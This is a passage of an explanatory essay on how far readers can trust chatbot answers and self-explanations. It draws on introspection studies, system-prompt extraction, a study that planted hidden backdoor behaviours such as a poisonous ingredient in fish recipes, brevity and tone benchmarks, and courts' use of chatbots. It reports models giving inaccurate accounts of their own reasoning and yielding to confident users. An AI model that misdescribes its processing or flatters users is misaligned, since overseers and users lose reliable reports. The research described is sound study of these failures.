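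The two colleagues' question about the API was also about a product, so ChatGPT had no special authority on it, even though OpenAI makes both. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge an assistant that made such a claim. Reading the documentation would be better, because models often abandon correct answers as well as wrong ones when a user asks "Are you sure?"

### Checking a claimed system prompt

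When a model recites its system prompt, it is reporting on text in its context, and the result may be exact, incomplete or invented. A refusal to share the prompt, or a denial that one exists, reveals little because the prompt may forbid disclosure.

A single transcript isn't enough to establish that a model has revealed its actual prompt. The model may have made up a typical chatbot prompt or repeated an older one that leaked before it was trained. If the transcript is a screenshot, the person who posted it may have edited it or cropped out an earlier message that told the model what to write. In early 2024 a supposed ChatGPT prompt went viral, but people who tried the same extraction trick got a text without the most provocative lines. Those lines were also missing from a video that the original poster had offered as proof.

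Asking repeatedly is more useful here than for most questions of fact. A model that invents a thousand words is unlikely to invent the same thousand in a new conversation, especially if the request is worded differently, so exact agreement across several accounts suggests that the model is copying something. If the text mentions a feature newer than the model's training data, the model can't have memorized that text in training.

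If the company has published its prompt, that is a better check. The company can also confirm the text, as xAI did with the instruction about Musk and Trump. Users can test the chatbot's behaviour too, for example by asking for two images if the supposed prompt limits it to one per request. Copies that disagree may all be genuine, because a company can change its prompt or try different versions on different users.

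### Whether models know themselves better than others do

A model's account of its own processing has special value only if it draws on information that an outsider with the same records would lack. Researchers call access to such information privileged access. In 2024 Binder and colleagues tested for it by training a model on records of its own behaviour, then asking it to predict what it would do in new situations. They trained a second model on the same records and asked it to predict the first model's behaviour too. If the first model's predictions are more accurate, it may be using information that the records don't contain.

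One model predicted its own answers better than a second model did, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the second model may have done worse only because it had different training data. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, add that a model might work out what it would answer and then describe that answer. Correct predictions would then not show that the model can report why it gives those answers.

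*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* tested 21 open models without extra training. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence. Researchers can measure that probability directly and compare it with the model's answer to a question about the sentence, such as whether it is grammatical. The models' answers matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

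Most of the newer studies also found no privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how a model would behave if a prompt were different. Each model became much better at predicting itself after training on data about its own behaviour, but the other model predicted it equally well after training on the same data. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that a model's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining its own behaviour.

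*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of how often they would behave in certain ways with how often they did. With only an abstract description of the behaviour, the correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.19 when the models were given a record of their past behaviour, and to 0.24 when they were given the exact test questions instead. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, reached 0.28 with the same record, so the models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour from it.

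*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much an explanation helped other models predict a model's behaviour. The model's own explanations helped more than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. Some models may have benefited from access to their own reasoning traces, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write traces, had an advantage too.

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity contains information about whether its answer will be correct that another model's activity lacks. Programs trained on the model's own activity had no general advantage over programs trained on another model's activity. But when two models agree on most questions, whatever predicts one model's mistakes tends to predict the other's, which can hide an advantage. On factual questions where the models disagreed, the advantage was about 5%. This is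 evidence that the model contains such information, but not that it can put it into words.

### Planting a concept

Researchers can test whether a model's report depends on its internal state by changing that state and seeing whether the report changes. A model processes text in successive stages called layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activations for a prompt in capital letters and subtracted those for a control prompt, which left a pattern that represents "all caps".

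Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, told Claude that he might inject thoughts into its activations. In some trials he added an activation pattern representing a concept, in others he added nothing, and he asked Claude whether it detected an injected thought. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought about loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer. Opus 4 and 4.1 identified the concept about 20% of the time with the best layer and strength of injection.

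A "no" from a model like this is only weak evidence that nothing was injected. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an injection, and the model misses 80% of injections but never reports one that didn't happen. A "no" then lowers the chance of an injection only to 0.8/1.8, or 44%. When the model correctly says "yes", it may also invent details. Lindsey warns that Claude's description of the injected thought as "overly intense" may have had no basis in its activations.

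Another of his experiments comes closer to asking a chatbot why it said something. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the conversation as Claude's reply. When asked about it, Claude called the reply an accident. But if he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional, even though it had not chosen it. Its account therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the visible text.

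Singh and colleagues argue that the detection experiment doesn't establish that a model monitors its own states. An injection makes the activations unusual, so a model that notices only that something is odd will pass. The researchers added a third condition, in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept and left the activations unchanged. Four open models often reported an injection in this condition too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. The researchers could not repeat Lindsey's test on the Claude models he used, because outsiders have no access to those models' activations.

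A model that can't distinguish the effect of its prompt from a change to its activations can't reliably explain what influenced its answer, though its reports can still be useful as a warning that something did. For someone who wants an explanation, this confusion matters more than the philosophical question of what counts as introspection.

A model's written answers can also contradict its internal activity. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the probabilities inside a model indicated that it had detected an injection, but its written answers normally denied this. The paper also describes research that traced the denial in Gemma 3 27B to a default "no" that evidence of an injection has to suppress.

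All these experiments are very different from ordinary use. The prompt in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), for instance, tells the model that the researcher will inject a thought in half of the trials. A chatbot normally gets no such warning before a stored memory influences its answer.

### Training a model to report what it has learned

Developers could train models to describe themselves more accurately. Pres and colleagues propose rewarding a model when its description of its behaviour matches what it does. If a model claims it would refuse a request but then complies, training can change either the claim or the behaviour.

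In a July 2026 experiment, Kutsyk and Zieliński tried to make models reveal behaviours that they don't normally mention (*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*). They made seven versions of Qwen3-14B, each with a hidden behaviour, and an eighth without one as a control. One version answered in French whenever the prompt contained a rare marker. Another added a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes only.

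A method called SAR compares a model's activations on its special training data with those on ordinary prompts. The difference is a pattern that represents the hidden behaviour. SAR then trains a small set of additional weights to keep this pattern active while the model answers general questions, such as whether anything is unusual about how it responds. Another term in the training objective keeps the model describing the behaviour in English, since it might otherwise answer in French.

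SAR revealed the hidden behaviour in all seven versions. An earlier method, Introspection Adapters, trains one set of additional weights on many models and then applies it to new ones. Its success rate ranged from 100% to zero, depending on the behaviour. Where it failed completely, more than 95% of its reports described a wrong behaviour. SAR made such false reports about half as often.

The training encourages false reports because the model practises on answers that already begin with "Yes" and then mention something unusual. It therefore learns to name a peculiarity whether or not it has one. SAR also requires the model's weights and its special training data. It could help a company check a model before release, but someone who has just received an odd answer from ChatGPT can't use it.

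### Reading the activity instead

Researchers with access to a model's activations can study how it works without asking it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of its activity estimated the size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done this, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That method also gives 95, but it isn't the one Claude had used.

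Tracing gives only a hypothesis, so researchers test it by changing the model's activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes one such test. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude answers "Austin", and its activity includes a pattern for Texas before it answers. When researchers replaced that pattern with one for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". If the pattern had not represented the state, the answer should not have changed this way.

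Such tests take a great deal of work for each prompt. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, are meant to provide readable descriptions with much less effort. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short English phrases. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only those phrases and tries to recreate the activation. Researchers train the two together and measure how much information survives:

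fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If the average squared error is 25 for the reconstructions and 100 for guessing the mean, the fraction of variance explained is 0.75. For three Claude models, this fraction was about 0.6 to 0.8, measured at a single layer of each.

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining it. Suppose the verbalizer always writes "rhyme" for activity about rhythm and "rhythm" for activity about rhyme. The reconstructor would learn the swapped meanings and reconstruct the activations just as well. Anthropic begins the training with summaries written by Claude and penalizes large departures from their style. This keeps the descriptions in fluent English but doesn't guarantee that they are true.

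The objection is strongest against a description that nobody has tested in another way. In one of Anthropic's cases, the verbalizer's text indicated that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the text to "mouse", turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This test is similar to replacing Texas with California. In another case, the descriptions suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data.

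Even a successful intervention can be interpreted in more than one way. Editing a description from "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized" changed a model's choices, and Anthropic took this as evidence about what the model had believed. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation could equally represent the task instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. They say Anthropic itself reads the descriptions for general themes and looks for independent confirmation.

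### When a self-report counts as evidence

The best argument for taking self-reports seriously is that they sometimes contain information that is hard to get otherwise. Users discovered Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump partly because Grok recited it. A model's own explanations can predict its behaviour better than explanations by other models, and Claude's reports sometimes depended on its activations. Asking also takes little effort, and a wrong explanation does little harm to someone who treats it as a guess.

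A model explains itself just as fluently when it has no relevant information, so readers can't tell from the text which reports are informed. An outside analyst with a good record of the model's behaviour can predict that behaviour better than the model can. Testing a model is therefore a better way to find out what it tends to do than asking it.

Readers can weigh a self-report with Bayes' rule, as they would a "yes". If one of the two colleagues had asked ChatGPT why it answered "no", it might have cited a stored memory about an older model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives this explanation 40% of the time when a memory was responsible and 30% of the time when it wasn't, because the explanation sounds reasonable either way. Someone who thought it 50% likely that a memory was responsible should raise that estimate to only 57%.

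The colleague could still use the explanation to decide where to look. If the list of saved memories included the older model, the colleague could delete the entry and ask the original question several more times in new conversations. A change from mostly "no" to mostly "yes" would be much better evidence than ChatGPT's explanation.

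## When a short answer is enough and when the reader needs more

Most questions don't justify asking several times or searching through saved memories. Someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of Mongolia wants a one-word answer, and it will almost certainly be correct. But users and companies also ask for short answers to questions that a few words can't answer well, and a short answer gives the reader less information to judge it by.

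### What happens when a model has to be brief

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 language models on 876 questions drawn from satirical material, such as articles in *The Onion* and its French and Spanish counterparts. The questions treat the satire as news. One asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National, a far-right party, wins the elections. The researchers' example of a bad answer is that Italy will send its Carabinieri under a confidential agreement called "Colère", which does not exist.

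Some questions came with a neutral system prompt or none. Others came with a prompt to answer concisely, briefly or in a few words. Three of the tested models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) then voted on whether each answer presented satire as fact.

Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse when told to be brief, by up to 20 percentage points. According to press reports, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 84% to 64% and GPT-4o's from 74% to 63%.

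The researchers also tested the effect of the user's tone, using 580 false or controversial claims. Ten models were significantly less likely to reject a claim when the user sounded confident ("I firmly believe that") than when the user sounded unsure ("Could it be true that"). The models that gave in to a confident user were often not the ones that suffered from brevity:

| | Worse when told to be brief | No significant effect of brevity |
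|---|---|---|
| **Worse when the user sounds confident** | DeepSeek V3 (0324), Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Grok 2, Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1 | DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Max |
| **No significant effect of tone** | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B |

The six models in the right-hand column may not be accurate when they answer briefly, because a model that repeats satire equally often with either prompt would also appear there. With about 440 questions per condition, the test could easily have missed a difference of less than six points.

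Each model also seems to have answered each question only once, with either a neutral prompt or a brief one. If the questions with brief prompts happened to be harder, every model would have done worse on them, so the 11 results aren't independent confirmations. Six models were unaffected, which suggests any such difference in difficulty was small.

In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), Matteo Dora of Giskard, the company behind Phare, suggests why telling a model to be brief can lead it to make things up. He argues that correcting a false premise takes more words than going along with it, because the model has to point out the premise, explain the error and supply the right information. A model told to be brief can therefore give only a short fabrication or an unhelpful refusal.

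Lack of room is a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it, and it can't be the whole explanation. The judges accepted any answer that said the model knew of no such event, and "I know of no such plan" is only six words. An instruction to answer "in a few words" may instead work like a leading question, because it implies that a short answer exists. Researchers could test this by adding "or say that the question is mistaken" to the brief prompts. If scores recovered, the word limit would not have been the main problem.

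Dora also notes that many companies ask for concise output to save time and money. Users may then get a worse answer because of an instruction they never saw, and the answer's brevity can make it seem confident.

These models are old, and none was a reasoning model. Giskard's second round, described in *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025), added reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They were better at rejecting false claims that the user stated outright, but no better when a question assumed something false. The announcement doesn't repeat the comparison of brief and neutral prompts, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown. Giskard sells tools for testing AI systems, which gives it a reason to emphasize faults.

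### Why wrong answers are often the longer ones

Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined how two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered three sets of factual questions. The prompt always asked for a concise answer. Wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones, and their lengths varied more.

Length alone was a fairly good warning sign. A detector that used only the length of one answer had an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Averaging the length over ten answers to the same question raised these scores to 0.72 and 0.71. One of the best-established methods, which measures how far repeated answers differ in meaning, reached 0.77 and 0.73.

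The paper suggests that a model elaborates to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that one mistake leads to others. Wrong answers may also be longer partly because the researchers counted refusals as wrong, and a polite refusal takes more words than a short answer such as the name of a city.

The two findings are compatible because Phare imposed brevity, while *The Illusion of Progress* kept the instruction the same and let the length vary, perhaps with the difficulty of the question. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions in 10 words each and gets 95 right, then answers 100 hard ones in 40 words each and gets 50 right. Its wrong answers average 37 words and its correct ones 20, so a long answer is more likely to be wrong. A 10-word limit could still make the model less accurate, for example by reducing its correct answers on the hard questions from 50 to 40.

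Whether a short answer is enough also depends on the question. "What is the capital of Mongolia?" has a true premise and a one-word answer. In a trivia experiment described below, the model's answers had a median length of two words, and 63% were correct even though the researchers deliberately included many questions the model was unsure about. Phare's published comparison of prompts covers only the satirical questions, so it doesn't show that brevity harms answers to ordinary ones.

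An answer can be accurate on its main point without being accurate throughout. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), a test with 827 Arabic questions, distinguishes wrong answers from partial hallucinations, which address the main question but add invented facts. If each statement in an answer has an independent 98% chance of being true, an answer with ten statements has only an 82% chance of being entirely correct. Extra length can make the main point more reliable while making the answer less likely to be correct throughout.

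An experiment could show how much each of these explanations matters. Researchers would ask the same questions, some with true premises and some with false ones, under several randomly assigned word limits, and count errors in the main point separately from errors in the additions. They would also have to separate the length of the final answer from the length of the reasoning before it, because a reasoning model can work through a problem at length and then reply in one word.

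### What a longer explanation does to the reader

Readers might use extra text to judge whether an answer is right, even if that text makes the answer no more accurate. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and usually its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

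The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which participants could not see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

In the first experiment, participants saw the explanations that the models wrote by default. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones:

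| Model | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers did only slightly better than chance at judging which answers were wrong, although the models' probabilities contained a good deal of information about this. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not significantly better at judging answers about it.

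Readers also trusted the answers too much, which accounted for most of their calibration error of about 0.29 for GPT-3.5. The error is probably smaller in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions spread fairly evenly across the models' confidence levels, and the two multiple-choice models got only 50% to 55% of them right. A reader who expects a chatbot to be right 85% of the time would be badly overconfident on these questions but might be about right on everyday ones. The choice of questions doesn't explain readers' poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones as easily, because that ability doesn't depend on how confident they are overall.

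In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third kind gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

Long explanations made readers more confident than short ones did, and short ones made them more confident than no explanation. But explanations didn't make readers better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

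The models had chosen their answers before writing the explanations, so a longer explanation could not have made an answer more accurate. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of length on the reader, but it can't show whether more room would have improved the answers, which is the question Phare addresses.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they did not test, why models write convincing explanations for low-confidence answers. Raters in post-training may prefer long, detailed answers, and a model that has already given an answer may generate whatever text best fits that answer.

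### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The explanations in the second experiment also began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and readers adjusted their estimates accordingly. The researchers had assigned these phrases regardless of the model's confidence, so they could then ask what would happen if the phrases matched it.

One study kept only responses whose wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. Readers' estimates of how likely each answer was to be correct were considerably better calibrated with these responses than with the default explanations. The estimates also separated right answers from wrong ones better for all three models, though still less well than the models' own probabilities did.

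This is a simulation, because no participant used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence. People who did might learn to rely more on its expressions of confidence, or stop noticing them. The method also depends on the model's confidence being informative, and post-training often makes that confidence less well calibrated.

Better judgement of the answers did not lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave their own answers after reading the model's and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Their accuracy didn't improve when the wording matched the model's confidence. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the right one.

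### Explanations, contradictions and looking things up

If explanations seldom help readers spot wrong answers, readers need another safeguard. Steyvers and colleagues report that studies of older AI systems that classify images or documents differ on whether explanations improve people's decisions. They cite a 2021 paper in which Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people rely less on wrong advice when a system is designed to make them think before accepting it. Readers can do this themselves by writing down an answer before asking the chatbot.

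Contradictions are a more specific warning, but an imperfect one. In one physics question in the experiment, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity afterward. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Later in the same explanation, it said they would have the same velocity. The doubt came from the instruction, and the model produced a bad reason for it. A reader who noticed the contradiction might have rejected a correct answer.

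Contradictions between separate answers are more useful. Asking twice and distrusting answers that conflict helped all four models that Kalai and colleagues tested. A reader can do the same in a few seconds, but this won't catch a mistake the model makes every time.

Looking something up can add information that the model's explanation lacks. Steyvers and colleagues told the trivia participants not to look anything up, so their results describe trust without checking. The closest thing to a test with checking comes from ConfidenceBench, where a volunteer who could search the web was well calibrated. One person is very thin evidence, and nothing shows that searching caused the good calibration. It is also unclear how many people would search, since participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment seldom looked even at the citations they were given.

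### Which part of the production matters

Readers who ask how an answer was produced may want to know about its sources, its hidden context or its reasoning, and explaining the wrong one wastes their time.

| What the reader wants to know | What to look at |
|---|---|
| Whether a date, price or rule is correct | A source, as close to the subject as possible |
| Whether a calculation or proof works | The reasoning, step by step |
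| Why the chatbot favoured a product or an opinion | The hidden context |
| Why somebody else got a different answer | The hidden context, and repeated answers |

For the first two questions, the reader doesn't need to know what really led the model to its answer. A reliable page or a valid proof is good evidence even if the model reached its answer some other way, so an unfaithful trace does no harm if the reader can check every step.

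The third question is about why the model behaved as it did, which neither a genuine link nor a sensible list of advantages explains. Readers usually can't see the hidden context, but they can change some of it by asking from an account without memory or using a chatbot from a company with nothing to sell. They can also leave the question unanswered and compare products in an independent review.

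### When checking is worth the trouble

All this takes time, and often it isn't worth it. Let p be the probability that the answer is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of checking. If the check would certainly catch an error in time, the reader should check when

p × L > c

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers to a certain kind of question are wrong, and checking an answer costs $1. If an error would cost $10, checking saves 0.05 × $10 = $0.50 on average, less than the check costs. If an error would cost $1,000, checking saves $50 on average and is clearly worthwhile. Checking breaks even when an error would cost $20.

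Few checks catch every error. If d is the probability that the check would catch an error, the condition becomes

d × p × L > c

Comparing what each check costs with the loss it prevents helps in choosing between them. Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and an undetected error would cause a loss of 1,000. If asking the same chatbot again costs 1 and catches 10% of its errors, it saves 5 on average, for a net gain of 4. If reading the official documentation costs 5 and catches 90%, it saves 45 on average, for a net gain of 40.

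The same rule leads to quite different advice for four ordinary questions. The numbers are invented, and 1 stands for the effort of a quick look-up.

| Question and check | p | L | d | Average saving | Cost | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city, for a quiz at home: look it up | 0.5% | 10 | 100% | 0.05 | 1 | No |
| Drug dose for a child: ask a pharmacist | 2% | 100,000 | 95% | 1,900 | 10 | Yes |
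| Which kettle to buy: read the page the chatbot cites | 20% | 30 | 10% | 0.6 | 1 | No |
| Which kettle to buy: read an independent review | 20% | 30 | 60% | 3.6 | 3 | Yes, just |
| A statistic in a political argument: find the official figure | 10% | 50 | 80% | 4 | 2 | Yes |

A one-word answer is enough when someone asks a model for a capital city in a quiz, because models rarely get capitals wrong and a mistake would do almost no harm. If someone is about to print the name on 10,000 maps, a mistake might cost 5,000 and looking the name up would save 25 on average, so the answer is worth checking.

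A reader who asks a chatbot for a child's drug dose needs a source, such as the leaflet in the packet or a pharmacist. Any estimate of the harm from a wrong dose is crude, but the reader would need a source even if the harm were a hundredth of the estimate. If the dose depends on body weight, the reader also needs the reasoning, because the chatbot can start from a correct rule and still get the total wrong. At 10 milligrams per kilogram, a child of 20 kilograms gets 200 milligrams, which anyone can check. The reader needs the context too, since the chatbot may have used a weight it stored a year ago. A short answer is dangerous if it leaves out assumptions that the reader would have recognised as wrong.

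When a chatbot recommends a product, the page it cites is the most convenient check but is nearly useless for detecting a hidden preference, because a biased recommendation can come with a genuine and accurate link. An independent review doesn't reveal the bias either, but it can keep the reader from buying a bad kettle. The loss would be far greater for a car, so several reviews would be worth reading.

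On a contested political question, the rule works for the facts in the answer, such as what a tax cut cost, but not for whether the tax cut was right. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about that, and no check would reveal an error. A one-sentence verdict is therefore the least useful answer. The reader needs the strongest arguments on each side, and some idea of whether the chatbot has adjusted its answer to suit the reader's views or those of the chatbot's owner. Asking again in a new conversation, as someone with the opposite opinion, takes a minute and shows how much the verdict depends on who asks.

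### When the error rate is unknown

Readers usually don't have a value for p, which they need to apply the rule. A published average may not apply to their question, their version of the model or a conversation in which they have already hinted at the answer they want. Their own impression is a poor substitute, given how bad the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study were at telling right answers from wrong ones.

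Often a rough idea is enough. Turning the rule around gives the error rate above which checking pays:

p > c / (d × L)

If a check takes one minute and always catches a wrong answer, it is worth doing when the chance of error is above 10% for an error that would waste 10 minutes, or above 0.1% for one that would waste 1,000. A reader who doesn't know whether a chatbot is wrong 2% or 20% of the time should check in the second case, because both rates are above 0.1%. The colleague who got the "no" about the API was in that position. If believing it wrongly would have wasted a working day, or 480 minutes, and testing the setting took one minute, the test was worthwhile at any error rate above about 0.2%.

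In between, the error rate matters, and readers can estimate it by checking a sample of answers to the kind of question they often ask. By the Wilson interval, the upper limit on the error rate falls below 5% only after 73 answers without a mistake. If the company changes the model in the meantime, the earlier answers may not reflect the new model's error rate.

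## Quoting a chatbot's answer as evidence

A person checking a chatbot's answer for their own use can stop once they are satisfied, but anyone who quotes it in an essay, a news report or a court filing is asking other people to rely on it. Those people usually see only the quoted words. The information they need to judge the answer depends on what kind of evidence it is.

### Testimony or an instrument reading

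Philosophers use the word "testimony" for anything we learn because another person tells us. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Richard Moran argues that a person who tells us something not only supplies evidence but also takes responsibility for its truth, so we can hold them to it if it is false. We trust a thermometer, which can't take such responsibility, because somebody has compared it with a better one and found it accurate to within, say, half a degree, and because we are using it in the conditions they tested.

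The best argument for calling a chatbot's answer testimony, rather than a reading like a thermometer's, is that it consists of sentences. A reader can understand what it claims, object to it and ask further questions. A company can also be held responsible for the answer. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot, rather than the airline, was responsible for the mistake.

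Hidden context makes it hard to say who is speaking, because the developer, a deployer, the user and the author of a retrieved page may all have contributed to the answer. A court can still make one company pay, but the prospect of compensation is little reason to believe the answer. A pharmacist who vouches for a dose has thought about that dose, whereas nobody at OpenAI thought about the "no" that one of the two colleagues received in March 2026.

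On the instrument view, researchers can count a model's errors, as they do in calibration tests, without deciding whether it means what it writes. But an error rate applies only to the conditions in which they measured it. A stored memory or a company's instruction can skew an answer without the reader knowing, just as a hidden heater can skew the reading of a thermometer that passed its laboratory test. A chatbot also has no single error rate, because people ask it about everything from capital cities to drug doses.

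In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2024), Ori Freiman argues that beliefs formed from a chatbot's answers are neither instrument-based nor testimony-based. Instruments give us signs to interpret rather than sentences, and the usual concept of testimony assumes a human speaker, so he proposes a third category, "technology-based beliefs". This category describes the situation better but doesn't tell a reader when to believe an answer. The instrument view is more useful for that, because someone can at least try to measure how often a system is wrong and in what conditions. Responsibility matters more after a mistake, when someone has to bear the consequences.

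### What a citation tells the reader

In April 2023, the American Psychological Association (APA), whose citation style is common in the social sciences, took something close to the instrument view. APA style normally treats a conversation that readers can't retrieve as a personal communication. Readers couldn't retrieve ChatGPT chats at the time, but a chat with ChatGPT has only one person in it. APA therefore compared quoting a chat to sharing an algorithm's output, and told writers to credit the algorithm's maker. According to a Brandeis University guide, APA also suggested that year that writers put the full transcript in an appendix, because each session is unique.

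Because some transcripts can now be shared, readers may be able to open a chat that a writer cites. Since September 2025, according to Normandale Community College, APA has had one format for a chat that the writer can link to and another for a tool in general or a chat without a usable link. Both formats still list the company as the author, and APA still doesn't treat the chat as something that a person told the writer.

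A link to a chat shows readers the visible messages but not the system prompt or stored memories, and it can stop working if the user deletes the chat. Texas Christian University's *Generative AI References in APA Style* (2026) gives a sample citation for a chat about Shelley's "Ozymandias". It includes the whole prompt but omits the model version, and it links to ChatGPT's front page instead of the chat. An example from Trinity University (2025) names the model as GPT-5. Augusta University explains that APA advises writers to keep prompts in their own records and leaves it to the writer whether to print them.

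The Modern Language Association (MLA), whose style is common in literary studies, doesn't count the chatbot as an author. An MLA entry describes what the chatbot generated, often by giving the prompt. According to the Geneva Graduate Institute, if a chat has no public link, writers using the *Chicago Manual of Style* should cite it in a note or in the text and leave it out of the bibliography. None of the three formats has a place to record the chatbot's memory, its settings or how many times the writer asked.

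Citation styles cover how to cite a chatbot's answer, but not whether it is good enough to cite. By 2025 Wikipedia's list of frequently discussed sources rated chatbots as generally unreliable. The Associated Press told its journalists in August 2023 to treat anything from a generative AI tool as unvetted source material. A reporter can still use an answer to find a document, then check and cite the document itself.

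### A judge asks what words mean

American courts often read a disputed word according to its ordinary meaning, which is what ordinary speakers would take it to mean. Judges usually consult dictionaries to find that meaning, but in 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, tried using chatbots.

Newsom's first case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, concerned a landscaper who had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. After someone was injured on it, the court had to decide whether his insurance for "landscaping" covered the claim. In a separate opinion, reproduced in EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024), Newsom described asking chatbots for the word's ordinary meaning and proposed that courts consider whether language models might help answer such questions. Colorado Lawyer (2026) explains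 that the landscaper lost because his insurance application had denied that he built any recreational or playground equipment, so the chatbots' definition did not decide the case.

Just over three months later, in *United States v. Deleon*, the Eleventh Circuit considered whether a robber had "physically restrained" a cashier, which would increase his recommended sentence. According to the court, Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at the cashier, taken the money and left, all within about a minute. Newsom asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini ten times each what the phrase ordinarily means. The wording of the answers varied, but he found that they consistently required "the application of tangible force", as quoted in The Decoder's *Ordinary chatbot answers could be an asset in court, judge suggests*. That definition seems to favour Deleon, but the court was bound by an earlier decision and upheld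 the increase.

Thirty answers are much better evidence than one. But by the Wilson interval, a model that gives the same answer ten times out of ten could still answer differently about a quarter of the time. All 30 runs used the same question, so they could show the effects of chance and of the choice of model, but not of the wording.

*The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports Newsom's reply to worries about variation in the model's answers. He thought the small differences probably resembled those in a survey of millions of Americans, so they might be a strength. But the spread of a model's answers depends partly on its temperature setting. Lowering the temperature would make the 30 answers more alike without any change in how Americans use the phrase.

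The wording of the question is a more serious problem. *What is the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained"?* invites a dictionary-style definition, while *Was a cashier held at gunpoint physically restrained?* requires the model to apply the phrase, and its answer may not follow from the definition. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) frames legal disputes as yes-or-no questions of this second kind and describes evidence that models' judgments are highly sensitive to phrasing. It argues that a model's judgments should also approximate those of lay readers, and that training on a huge body of text isn't enough to prepare a model for the task. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues put the objection, "Don't Take Their Word for It", in the subtitle of *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation*.

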